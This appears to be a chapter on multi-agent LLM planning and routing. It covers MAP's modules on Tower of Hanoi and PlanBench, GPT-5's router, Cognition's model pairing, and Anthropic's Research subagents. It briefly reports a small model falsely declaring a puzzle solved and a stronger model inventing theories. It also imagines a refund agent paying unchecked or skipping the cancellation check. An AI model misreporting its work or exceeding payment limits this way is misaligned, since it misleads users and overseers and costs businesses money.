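Much of the rise from 11% to 74% on three disks, the result people usually quote, doesn't come from the modules. Two worked examples alone raised GPT-4 to 46%. MAP's TaskDecomposer also had a written strategy for choosing subgoals, and GPT-4 solved 50% when given that strategy with chain-of-thought prompting. It is therefore fairer to compare MAP's 74% with 50%, or about 18 puzzles out of 24 with about 12. The paper also reports 100% for MAP's best plan out of five runs on each puzzle, but picking the best plan requires knowing the answer.

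PlanBench is a set of artificial planning problems. In its Logistics problems, trucks carry packages within cities and planes carry them between cities. *AlgoPilot* (2026) describes Mystery Blocksworld as a block-stacking task with disguised names, so that an action might be called "attack" or "overcome". *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) says the disguise shows how much a model depends on common sense about blocks. Mondal and colleagues left out tree search on these problems because it was too expensive, and on Mystery Blocksworld they also left out the TaskDecomposer. MAP's gains on Mystery Blocksworld therefore come from a much simpler loop of proposing, checking and predicting, and they depend on worked examples. Without examples, MAP solved 8.2% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems.

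StrategyQA is the only one of these tests that isn't an artificial puzzle. Its questions take several steps of reasoning, such as whether Aristotle owned a laptop. MAP, run without its Evaluator and Orchestrator, answered three more questions in a hundred correctly than chain-of-thought prompting did. That was its smallest gain over a rival, apart from the test with changed rewards, where MAP did slightly worse.

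The extra calls don't fully explain MAP's higher scores. Tree of thought used about 46 calls per three-disk puzzle and solved 6%, while a version of MAP that stored the answers to repeated prompts used about 42 calls and solved 77%. Tree of thought did no better when given MAP's prompts. These results are good evidence that MAP's division of labour suited GPT-4 better than tree of thought's, in which one module both proposes moves and predicts their results. A smaller model, Llama 3 70B, also improved, from 29% with chain-of-thought prompting to 50% with MAP.

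Even the efficient MAP read about 47,000 tokens per puzzle, while GPT-4 with worked examples read about 800. That many tokens would be enough for about 36 attempts with chain-of-thought prompting. A short program could then pick out any attempt that reached the goal legally, but Mondal and colleagues didn't compare MAP with this approach. MAP also needs new prompts for each kind of task. In the Hanoi version, every module's prompt repeats the rules and gives two worked examples, and the Monitor's examples show how to compare a number's position with the length of its list. Momennejad herself called the test problems "toy research tasks".

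### Removing the Monitor

Mondal and colleagues also removed parts of MAP one at a time and ran it again on three-disk puzzles. It solved 50% without the TaskDecomposer and 32% without tree search. Removing the Monitor lowered the success rate the most, to 27%, and raised the share of illegal moves from 0% to 31%.

In a Microsoft Research talk with the same title as the journal article, Momennejad attributed "up to 31% hallucination" to "the other methods". In the preprint's tables, the 31% is for MAP without its Monitor. GPT-4 alone made illegal moves 30% of the time with three disks and 50% with four, so Momennejad understated how badly the other methods did. Both the talk and the tables report that MAP made no illegal moves on the Tower of Hanoi. On the route with a locked door, however, one table lists 1% invalid actions for MAP, although the preprint's text reports none on any of the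 route tasks.

The experiment shows that checking moves helps a great deal. It doesn't show that the checker has to be a separate language model, because the version without a Monitor did no checking. Mondal and colleagues didn't test GPT-4 checking its own moves within one conversation, or a few lines of code applying the two rules. For this puzzle, the code would take less computation than a language model and couldn't misread a list, but a checker in a commercial product may not have such exact rules to apply.

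In the run that the researchers examined, MAP failed on six of 24 puzzles. In all six it made moves that brought it no closer to the subgoal, and in five it returned to a position it had already visited. The Actor and the Evaluator each made errors in every failed puzzle, and the TaskDecomposer chose a bad subgoal in two. The Monitor, Predictor and Orchestrator made no errors. Ordinary code could replace those three modules on this puzzle, since they apply rules, update lists and compare positions. The other three have to judge which move or subgoal is promising, and MAP has nothing to check that judgement. Increasing the search depth from two to three took about 50% more calls, but MAP solved 69% of puzzles instead of 72%.

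### Reasoning models without the modules

GPT-4 is now several generations old. Newer reasoning models can propose a move in their chain of thought, notice that it is illegal and try another. They perform some of the functions of MAP's modules in a single call, though no software outside the model makes them do so.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested several reasoning models available in early 2025, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude solved nearly all five-disk Hanoi puzzles, which take 31 moves, whereas MAP solved only 24% with four disks. Unlike MAP's test, this one used ordinary disks and pegs, which a model has probably seen many times in training. At about eight disks, or 255 moves, the models began to fail completely. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, though most had plenty of their token budget left.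 Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Claude's errors were also erratic, as it made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

Critics doubted that these failures revealed a lack of reasoning. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports preliminary tests in which models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, solved the 15-disk puzzle with very high accuracy by writing a short program instead of listing all 32,767 moves. The program is a textbook exercise, so the result may reflect recall more than planning, but it suggests that the difficulty was in carrying out a long solution without error. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) likewise describes the failures as especially clear when models had to give a full solution in one pass.

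That does not seem to be the whole explanation. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had a model make each move through a tool and see the resulting position before choosing the next, but it failed at the same sizes as before. The tool did the Predictor's job perfectly, so knowing the current position was evidently not enough. This fits the finding that MAP's own errors came from choosing moves and judging positions.

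Smaller models still make the kind of error that the Monitor prevents. In *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, without its reasoning mode, moved a large disk onto a smaller one at move 23 of a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle. It made dozens more invalid moves and reported the puzzle solved at move 63, although a solution needs at least 127 moves. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) tested four older open models without reasoning training, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. None solved any of the 40 Logistics problems, and the best solved 35% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems.

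Stronger models now do far better. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested several models with and without a modular system. GPT-5-mini solved 73% of a range of Tower of Hanoi puzzles alone and 91% with the modular system. The table shows their PlanBench results beside MAP's, but only the large gaps are meaningful because the problem samples and grading methods differ.

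| System | Logistics (% solved) | Mystery Blocksworld (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, chain-of-thought prompting | 17 | 10.6 |
| MAP on GPT-4 | 24 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 49.3 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.4 in the modular system | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 96.8 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the modular system | 97.5 | 97.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash does so well alone that the modules can improve almost nothing. The modules seem to help GPT-5.4 much more, but this modular system works quite differently from MAP. An orchestrator first translates the problem into PDDL, a formal language that lists what each action requires and changes. A conventional planning program then searches for a solution. If a validator reports errors, the orchestrator calls specialised agents to repair the translation, for example by fixing its syntax or adding a missing constraint. Because the planning program solves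 the problem once the language models have translated it, the perfect scores are evidence for giving a model an exact planning tool, but provide little evidence about dividing planning among several language models.

GPT-5.4 working alone also scored puzzlingly low, averaging 28% over four kinds of PlanBench problem, while the older and smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. Differences in how much reasoning each model did may explain part of that gap. The scores are also uncertain because GPT-5-mini graded the answers. When La Malfa and colleagues had it grade the same GPT-5.4 outputs three times, the success rate on one task varied by as much as 12 percentage points.

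The modular system sometimes made performance worse. On hard versions of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% of puzzles alone but only 20% with the extra modules. GPT-5-mini improved with them, from about 13% to 34%. Modules that make up for one model's weakness can evidently hinder a model without that weakness.

MAP's results are still good evidence that separate modules helped GPT-4 plan, but weak evidence for buying a similar design now, because at least one newer model solves nearly all of these PlanBench problems without help. Mondal and colleagues ran MAP only on GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, so their results don't show whether its modules would help a reasoning model on harder problems. Dividing the work may still help on very long tasks. For example, researchers have since solved much larger Hanoi puzzles by having several model calls vote on each move.

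### The comparison with the brain

The preprint compares MAP's modules with parts of the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain involved in planning and decisions. It pairs the Monitor with the anterior cingulate cortex, which neuroscientists associate with detecting conflict. It pairs the Predictor and Evaluator with the orbitofrontal cortex, and the TaskDecomposer and Orchestrator with the anterior prefrontal cortex. It gives no counterpart for the Actor. The preprint develops this comparison mainly in its closing pages, while the journal version mentions the brain in its title and presents the modules as inspired by it.

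The analogy usefully suggested which jobs to separate, and that planning might come from repeated exchanges among specialised parts. But reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, suggested many of the same divisions. It already had methods with separate parts for proposing actions, predicting their results and judging how good a situation is. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge this influence, but add that the Monitor and the Orchestrator have no obvious counterpart in reinforcement learning. The Monitor, which mattered most in their experiment, has a simple engineering justification: they say they needed it because language models break rules.

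The match with the brain is also loose. In neuroscience, conflict monitoring usually means noticing that two incompatible responses are competing, as when someone must name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. MAP's Monitor instead compares a single move with written rules. Designs also differ in how they assign functions to brain regions. *Brain-inspired AI Agent* (2024), which proposes an agent with ten functions, assigns the anterior cingulate cortex to emotion and lists the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex under decision-making, reasoning and optimisation. SPIRAL, a planner by Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues, uses three specialised agents inside a tree search, whereas MAP has six modules.

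None of MAP's experiments tests whether a brain-like division is better than another sensible one. Removing a module shows that MAP relied on it, but an equally good planner might merge the Predictor with the Evaluator, or replace half the modules with code. Showing that the brain-like division is better would require comparing MAP with designs that divide the work differently but have the same budget, information and checks. The closest comparison in the published results is with tree of thought, which lacked both a subgoal module and a separate check for illegal moves.

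## Choosing which component runs next

In MAP, ordinary code decides which module runs next. It sends the Monitor every move the Actor proposes, regardless of what GPT-4 writes, and stops after ten moves. A designer can instead let the language model choose each step, or train a router, which sends each request to one of several models or tools.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, which Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote in December 2024, distinguishes workflows from agents. In a workflow, models and tools follow "predefined code paths", whereas in an agent the model directs its own process and decides which tools to use. By this definition, MAP is a workflow and the program that booked the Leeds train is an agent.

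Anthropic treats routing as a kind of workflow. One component classifies the input, and code then starts the process for that class. The classifier may be a language model, but the system is still a workflow because the classifier can only pick from paths a programmer has written.

### One refund request, three ways

Suppose the train operator cancels the traveller's 18:30 from London. The traveller takes a coach home for £22 and writes to the ticket seller, asking for a refund of the £49 fare and mentioning the cost of the coach. The seller's policy is to refund cancelled trains in full and to repay onward travel if the customer has a receipt.

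With fixed code, a program looks up the booking and checks the operator's records to see whether the 18:30 ran. If it didn't, the program pays £49 and sends a standard email. A language model might still find the booking reference in the message or word the reply, but it can't change the order of the steps. The seller can list every path in advance, test each one and be sure that no payment comes before the check. However, the program has no branch for the coach, so it either ignores the £22 or passes the whole message to a member of staff.

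A trained router learns from past messages that staff have sorted into categories. For a new message x, it estimates the probability of each category k and chooses the most likely one, k\*, if that probability reaches a threshold τ:

k\* = argmaxₖ P(k | x), if P(k\* | x) ≥ τ; otherwise, a person decides

Suppose the router gives this message a probability of 0.62 for a refund, 0.30 for a complaint and 0.08 for technical support. With a threshold of 0.6 the message goes to the refund process, and with a threshold of 0.7 it goes to a person. The router can handle wordings that no programmer thought of. The seller knows that every message will end up in one of a few processes, and can ensure that technical support has no tool for paying out money. But the seller can't be sure which process a new message will reach, and the threshold doesn't help when the router gives the wrong category a high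 probability. The coach is still a problem, because the message contains two requests and the router picks one category. Anthropic gives refund requests as an example of a good use for routing, provided the categories are distinct and the classifier is accurate.

If the language model chooses the steps, it gets tools to read bookings, train records and the policy, make payments and write to the customer. It could confirm the cancellation, find the rule on onward travel, refund the £49 and ask for the coach receipt, although no programmer wrote that sequence. On another run, it might pay the full £71 without asking for a receipt, or skip the check on the train because the message sounds convincing. The seller can't predict how many steps the model will take or what they will cost. Anthropic warns of higher costs and compounding errors in agents, and advises developers to start with the simplest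 design and add complexity only when it demonstrably improves results.

A seller can combine these methods. The model could run the conversation while code blocks the payment tool until the train record confirms the cancellation. The code could also cap the payment at the fare unless a staff member has approved a receipt.

Salesforce has moved some steps in its Agentforce agents from the language model to fixed rules. Its Atlas Reasoning Engine, which chooses an agent's next action, originally relied on a model to match a request to a topic and then pick among the actions the customer had allowed for that topic. In late 2025 Salesforce introduced Agent Script, a language in which customers can write some steps as fixed conditions and leave others to the model. Salesforce said it did this because business processes need consistent results, which a model following written instructions doesn't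 always deliver. This is the vendor's own explanation, and it doesn't include a measurement of how many errors the rules prevent.

### MRKL and Maestro

AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of language models, produced a well-known early design that puts a router in front of specialised modules. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) calls the design Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language, or MRKL (pronounced "miracle"). The router sends each input to one of a set of modules, which the paper calls experts. Each has a job that a person can name, unlike the experts in a mixture-of-experts network. Some MRKL experts are neural, such as a general language model or a smaller specialised one. Others are ordinary software, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database query. An expert's output can be the final answer or the input to another expert, and any input that fits no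 other expert goes to the general language model.

The design was a response to the weaknesses of language models in 2022. They couldn't look up current or private information, they were bad at arithmetic, and training them on a new task could damage their performance on old ones. Karpas and colleagues argued that with separate experts, a developer could add a new ability and retrain only the router, and that the existing abilities were guaranteed not to suffer. The guarantee holds for each expert on its own but not for the whole system, because a retrained router might send the new expert some requests that an old one used to answer correctly.

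The router also has to give the chosen expert the right input. A calculator needs numbers and an operation, which the router must extract from text such as "I lost one ball." Karpas and colleagues tested this step with a 7-billion-parameter model, training a short prompt prefix while leaving the model's weights unchanged. They trained it on one-digit problems and tested it on numbers of up to nine digits. With the calculator, the system got every addition right and at least 98% of multiplications at every length. GPT-3, which had no calculator, got 100% of two-digit additions right, but only 25.5% of four-digit ones and 9.3% of five-digit ones.

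The calculator makes no mistakes, so every error came from the numbers or operations that the model passed to it. Those errors became common when the test questions differed from the training examples in other ways. A model trained on numerals got 15.6% right when the questions spelled the numbers out as words, although training on words worked well for both words and numerals. A model trained only on multiplication averaged 48.3% on addition, with large differences between runs, compared with over 99% when training and testing used the same operation. An exact tool is therefore only as reliable as the step that fills in its inputs, and in 2022 that step needed training examples much like the questions it would be used on.

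These experiments don't test whether the router picks the right expert. Karpas and colleagues left that problem "for a separate discussion". In *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of agent designs, Xu (2026) says MRKL-style routing makes systems easier to govern because people can audit the structured interfaces between the model and its tools. This is plausible for the calculator, where an auditor can see exactly which numbers went in, but less convincing for the router, because a record that a message went to the refund process doesn't show why the router sent it there.

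AI21 built a MRKL system called Jurassic-X, which a few partners were piloting in 2022. In March 2025 it launched Maestro, which AI21 Labs' *AI21 Introduces Maestro, the World's First AI Planning and Orchestration System* (2025) presents as a way to make other companies' models more accurate. According to SoftwareOne's product description, *Maestro*, the system compares several strategies for a task, estimates each one's cost and chance of success, then creates and runs a plan and checks the results against the user's requirements. AI21 Labs' *AI21 Launches Maestro on Amazon VPC* adds that it checks results at every step and adjusts how much computing power it uses to stay within a budget.

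Like MRKL, Maestro uses a separate component to coordinate models and other resources. But MRKL's router mainly decides where an input should go, whereas Maestro plans a series of steps, weighs their cost and checks the outcome. Globes' *AI21 launches Maestro planning and orchestration system* lists Amnon Shashua and Yoav Shoham among AI21's founders, and both co-wrote the MRKL paper. This overlap makes some influence likely, but it doesn't by itself show that Maestro was developed from MRKL.

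AI21 claims that its Maestro system raised the accuracy of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by "up to 50%" on complex tasks. This figure is only the best case, and it doesn't separate the effect of choosing a better plan from the effect of checking the results.

### The router in GPT-5

In August 2025, GPT-5's router chose between the fast model and the reasoning model using four signals, according to OpenAI: the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". The company continued to train the router on data about when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the models handled further queries.

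Some of these training signals are hard to interpret. A user who switches to the reasoning model has probably had a poor answer from the fast one, but a user who doesn't switch may not have noticed a mistake. Users may also prefer a quick, pleasant reply to a slow, correct one.

The router broke almost immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it had been out of action for "a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said OpenAI was also changing how the router chose between models, and promised to show users which model was answering and to make it easier to start the reasoning model manually.

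Repairing the fault didn't end the complaints. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that many users disliked losing control, and OpenAI soon brought back the older GPT-4o for paying customers. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois whose lab has studied routing, believed that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models and combined their answers, which could contradict each other. He couldn't confirm this. Other people in the industry told Goldman that the approach had a future, partly because a company can upgrade one model without retraining the rest.

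Some users suspected that the router was there to save OpenAI money, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that users had no reason to trust a company with this choice, because platforms will push people towards the cheapest option whenever they can. Yet Altman said that in the router's first days, use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The router could still have sent some difficult questions to the cheaper model, but overall it increased the use of the expensive one.

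That increase may have contributed to the router's removal. Automatic switching ended for free and Go users on 11 December 2025, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025). OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat experience. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, relaying a WIRED report, also cites an unnamed source who said the router had reduced daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. The Decoder adds that the cost of running those models was a factor. A router can apparently pick the model that gives the better answer and still make the product less popular.

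OpenAI had meanwhile begun using the router for safety as well. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, announced a test in which the router could send individual messages in sensitive or emotional conversations to a more careful model, as Willison recorded. On 3 October, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that the fast model now handled signs of acute distress as well as the reasoning model did, so the router would send such messages to the fast model instead. Free and Go users lost this safeguard when OpenAI removed the router for them. OpenAI justified the removal by saying that its new default model scored better on safety tests.

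Paying users kept automatic switching, but OpenAI gradually made it less prominent. In March 2026 it became a setting called "Auto-switch to Thinking" in a configuration menu, according to a copy of OpenAI's notice in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). According to an independent guide by AI Toolbox, the Instant level stopped switching automatically to a thinking level on 14 September 2026.

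With GPT-6, which reached ChatGPT in October 2026, users have taken over most of the routing by choosing how much thinking they want. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list levels from Instant to Extra High, all running on GPT-6 Sol for paying users. The separate Pro level uses GPT-6 Astra.

Neither Altman's usage figures nor You's comments show how well the router chose. A direct test would be to run the same requests through both models, grade all the answers, and compare the router with a random choice that used the reasoning model equally often. Suppose the fast model can answer 70 of 100 requests correctly, and the reasoning model can answer the same 70 and 15 more. Sending 20 requests to the reasoning model at random would give 73 correct answers on average, so a company that reported only the improvement over the fast model could make a router that chose no better than chance look helpful.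 A perfect router could also send 20 requests, include all 15 that benefit, and get 85 correct answers.

### Asking a stronger model for help

GPT-5's router had to judge each message before a model had worked on it, but the difficulty of some tasks becomes clear only halfway through. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin and the code editor Windsurf, tried letting the model already doing the work decide when it needed help. In this design, which Yan (2026) calls a "smart friend" in *Multi-Agents*, a cheap, fast model does the task and can call a stronger, more expensive model as a tool. This reverses the more common arrangement, in which a strong lead agent delegates parts of the task to weaker subagents.

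In October 2025 Cognition paired its own fast model, SWE-1.5, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The combination was cheap and quick, but it closed only a small part of the quality gap between the two models. According to Yan, SWE-1.5, the weaker model, had to recognise when a problem was too hard for it, and it was poor at judging when to ask for help and what to ask. He concluded that the weaker model set the limit on quality.

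A simple calculation shows why. Let f be the share of tasks that the first model would fail alone, r the share of those failures on which it asks for help, and s the share of those requests that lead to success. If asking never spoils a task that the first model would have solved, then:

success = (1 − f) + f × r × s

Suppose the first model would fail 40% of tasks alone, and a second model succeeds on 75% of those passed to it. If the first model passes on 90% of the tasks it would fail, the pair succeeds on 87% of all tasks. If it passes on only 20% of them, the pair succeeds on 66%, barely above the first model's 60% alone. Even a perfect second model would raise that 66% only to 68%, because most of the difficult tasks would never reach it.

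Yan suggests several ways to make the first model ask for help more often. A developer could have it consult the stronger model at least once on every task, train it to judge its own limits better, or tell it always to ask about particular problems, such as merge conflicts, where two sets of changes to the same code clash. If the harness enforces such a rule, fixed code again decides when to call the stronger model. Compulsory calls cost money even on easy tasks, and a call at the start may come before the real difficulty appears.

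The two models also have to exchange the right information. If the weaker model selects what to send, it may leave out what it has misunderstood. Cognition found it better to send a copy of the whole context and have the weaker model ask a broad question, such as "what should I do?" The stronger, more expensive model then has more to read, which reduces the savings. Even the whole context may lack information the stronger model needs, such as the contents of a file the weaker model never opened. The stronger model should then tell the weaker one to read the file and ask again, but by default it often makes up a theory instead.

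Cognition's next model, SWE-1.6, did better in this role, but not as well as the company wanted. Yan attributes the remaining problem to training, and says Cognition will train future models for this kind of exchange.

The design worked well, by Yan's account, when Cognition paired Claude and GPT models of similar strength in production. The first model then had to choose which model was better at the current part of the task, such as finding a bug, interpreting an image or writing tests, rather than detect that a task was too hard. The formula suggests another reason strong pairs are easier to build. If the first model fails only 10% of tasks, calling the second model on 20% of those failures instead of 90% lowers overall success by about 5 percentage points, compared with 21 in the earlier example. The second model also has less to add, which fits Yan's remark that the gains came in the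 trickiest cases.

Yan doesn't say how large those gains were, and Cognition sells the products he describes. His account also leaves open whether the second model helped because it had different strengths or because any second attempt would have helped. Comparing the Claude and GPT pair with two copies of the same model, on the same tasks and budget, would help settle that.

Yan notes that Anthropic has launched a similar experiment, called "advisor strategy", in which its smaller models can call its larger ones. He expects this to make the larger models better at advising smaller ones. But the same kind of pairing disappointed Cognition with SWE-1.5, so the experiment's success will depend heavily on how well Anthropic's smaller models judge when they need help.

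## Lead agents, subagents and memory

Cognition found that a weaker model got better help from a stronger one when it sent its whole context. In many multi-agent systems, by contrast, a lead agent gives each subagent a short description of its task and gets back a short account of what it found, so neither sees most of what the other has read. Designers of long-term memory face the same choice when they decide how much of last month's conversation a model sees today.

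### Claude's Research feature

Anthropic's assistant Claude has a feature called Research for questions that need a lot of searching, such as which of 20 European train operators repay the cost of onward travel after a cancellation. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) explains how the feature worked in June 2025.

1. The lead agent works out an approach and saves its plan to a memory outside its context. The system cuts any context that grows beyond 200,000 tokens, and the plan could be in the part that disappears.
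2. The lead agent starts several subagents, usually three to five, and gives each a different part of the work, such as five operators.
3. Each subagent searches in its own context, judges the results, refines its searches and returns its findings.
4. The lead agent waits for all of them, combines their findings and decides whether it needs more. If two operators' rules are still unclear, it can start another subagent.
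5. A citation agent receives the report and the source documents, and finds the places where the report needs citations.
6. The traveller receives the report with its citations.

Separate contexts let the system read more text than fits in one model's context. If four subagents each read 80,000 tokens of web pages and return a 1,000-token summary, they read 320,000 tokens in total, while the lead agent receives only 4,000. But the lead agent then depends on those summaries. If one subagent leaves out that an operator pays for taxis only after midnight, the lead agent has no sign that anything is missing. Anthropic therefore suggests that subagents save long outputs as files and return only a reference, so that details aren't lost when the lead agent restates them.

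The lead agent also has to divide the work well, and early versions often didn't. Some started 50 subagents for a simple question. When the lead agent gave an instruction as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. In response, Anthropic had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. The lead agent's prompt now also includes guidelines on how much effort to spend. Finding a simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison might need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might need more than ten.

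In the 2025 version, the subagents couldn't coordinate with each other, and the lead agent couldn't redirect them once they had started. If one subagent found a table of all 20 operators' rules in its first minute, the others would keep searching. One slow subagent could also hold up the whole system.

### How much credit the division deserves

Anthropic reports that its Research feature, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. Anthropic doesn't give the test questions or either score. If the figure is a relative gain on a test with a maximum score, Opus 4 alone scored at most 53% of that maximum (1 / 1.902 ≈ 0.53).

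Anthropic cites a request from its testing for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched slowly, one company after another, and failed, while the system with subagents divided the companies among them and succeeded. This task is unusually easy to divide because one company's board has almost no bearing on another's.

Dividing the work among agents also uses more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a system with several agents uses about 15 times as many, nearly four times the single agent's total. If the internal test followed the same pattern, part of the 90.2% gain may come from the extra tokens rather than from the division of work.

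Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, makes this more likely. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. If yᵢ is the score of system i, ŷᵢ the score predicted from its token use and ȳ the average score, then:

share of variance explained = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

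A share of 80% means that scores follow token use closely, so a system with subagents might do well mainly because it reads more, regardless of how it divides the reading. Suppose every doubling of tokens adds 10 points to any design's score. A system that uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent would then gain about 19 points, and someone who compared only the two scores would wrongly credit that gain to the division of labour. Anthropic similarly says that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

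Dividing the work among subagents can still help. A single agent may be unable to use the extra tokens well once its context is full, and working in parallel saves time. Anthropic says that running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. The 80% figure is also only a correlation, and Anthropic doesn't say which systems it compared. More capable systems may both search for longer and score higher. Only a comparison at equal token use could separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of using more tokens.

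Upgrading the model can improve results more than spending more tokens. Anthropic found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 helped more than giving Sonnet 3.7 twice the token budget.

### Two agents writing one program

The day before Anthropic published its account, Cognition argued against this kind of design in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). Yan imagined two subagents making a copy of the video game Flappy Bird. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. Giving both subagents the full request would prevent some misunderstandings, but the bird and background might still clash in style because neither subagent can see what the other is doing. Yan wrote that "actions carry implicit decisions" and that conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

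The same thing can happen in the code for a train-booking agent. Agent A writes a function that looks up fares, and Agent B writes one that accepts a pair of trains only if they cost £120 or less in total. Agent A's function returns fares in whole pence, a common way to avoid rounding errors, but Agent B's function treats them as pounds. The table shows the result for two pairs of trains, one within the limit and one above it.

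| Fares from Agent A | Limit in Agent B's code | Trains costing £103 | Trains costing £125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pence | 120 (pounds) | 10,300 is too much: rejected | 12,500 is too much: rejected |
| Pounds | 12,000 (pence) | 103 is within the limit: accepted | 125 is within the limit: accepted |
| Pence | 12,000 (pence) | 10,300 is within the limit: accepted | 12,500 is too much: rejected |

Neither choice is wrong by itself, and each function could pass every test its own agent wrote. Someone would soon discover the mismatch in the first row, because the program would never book anything. The mismatch in the second row is worse, because the program seems to work until someone notices an expensive ticket.

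The traveller's request doesn't specify units, so copying it to both agents wouldn't help. A lead agent could tell them in advance to use pence, much as Parnas would have programmers agree on an interface. But even a small program involves many decisions, and the lead agent can specify only those it foresees. If two agents make ten unspecified decisions independently, with a 95% chance of agreeing on each, they have only about a 60% chance of agreeing on all ten (0.95¹⁰).

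In 2025, Yan's solution was to have one agent do the work in order, in one continuous context. An agent that has just written a search function returning pence still has that code in its context when it writes the budget check. If the context grows too long, another model can compress the history into its key details, events and decisions. Cognition had trained a small model to do this, though Yan calls such compression hard to get right. As with a subagent's summary, anything the compressed history omits is lost to later steps.

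Yan accepted subagents for narrower jobs. He noted that Claude Code at the time used them mainly to answer well-defined questions and never ran them in parallel with the main agent. He argued from Cognition's experience and gave no measurements of how often parallel agents clashed.

### One writer with many helpers

By April 2026 Cognition had begun using several agents together, but mostly let only one of them change the code, a restriction Yan sums up as "writes stay single-threaded". The others search, advise or review. Devin can ask a subagent called DeepWiki how a codebase works, for example. In the fare example, such a subagent might report that the company's existing code stores money in pence, and the single writer would then use pence in both functions. Yan attributes the change partly to newer models, which use tools more readily and are better at summarising what they know for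 others.

Cognition also lets a manager Devin split a large job, such as a change affecting a dozen services, among child Devins that it starts and coordinates. Yan describes several problems with this approach. Managers gave overly detailed instructions, even when they had little context on the code. They also acted as if their children had information that only the managers had seen. Children didn't pass on discoveries that their siblings needed, because training had never required models to do so. Cognition has worked on each problem but hasn't fully solved any.

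Child Devins fit awkwardly with the single-writer rule. Each may be the only writer for its own part of the code, but if they work at the same time, several agents are changing one company's software. Two of them could choose different units for money. Yan says the manager keeps their decisions consistent, but he doesn't report how often their work conflicts.

Yan notes that Cognition and Anthropic reached similar conclusions in June 2025 about starting with agents that only read. Anthropic also warned that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does, and that agents weren't yet good at coordinating in real time. Research mostly follows the single-writer rule too, because its subagents gather material and its lead agent combines it.

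The companies differ more over how much the agents should share. Cognition generally advises sharing as much context as possible, except in code review. Anthropic treats separate contexts as an advantage, because they make each investigation more independent and leave the lead agent with less to read. It also recommends letting subagents save finished work, including code, directly to files, which gives a system several writers. Anthropic thought in 2025 that agents would eventually work concurrently and start new subagents as needed, whereas Yan thinks that free-form networks of agents negotiating with each other are "mostly a distraction".

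Part of the disagreement probably comes from the work each company had in mind. A program won't work correctly if two of its functions use different units for the same fare, while a report can tolerate findings expressed in different ways. Yan acknowledges that large groups of agents have built a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions). He argues that those projects had a simple, verifiable test of success, which most real software lacks. Like the clicks in Simon's safe, such a test would reveal a mismatched unit before anyone built on it.

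### Magentic-One's two ledgers

Microsoft had published a different design in November 2024. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes an Orchestrator that directs four specialists: WebSurfer uses a browser, FileSurfer reads files, Coder writes programs and ComputerTerminal runs them. ComputerTerminal doesn't use a language model. The Orchestrator calls the specialists in turn (*Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, 2025), so they don't make decisions at the same time without seeing each other's results.

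The Orchestrator keeps two written records, called ledgers. The task ledger contains the facts it has, the facts it needs to look up, those it needs to work out, its educated guesses and a plan. Listing guesses separately lets the system use what the model remembers from training without treating it as established. The progress ledger contains the Orchestrator's answers to five questions, which it asks itself again at every step. If the traveller had put the question about the 20 train operators to Magentic-One, the answers might look like this:

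| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Is the request complete? | No, six operators remain |
| Is the team repeating itself? | Yes, WebSurfer has opened the same broken page twice |
| Is it making progress? | No |
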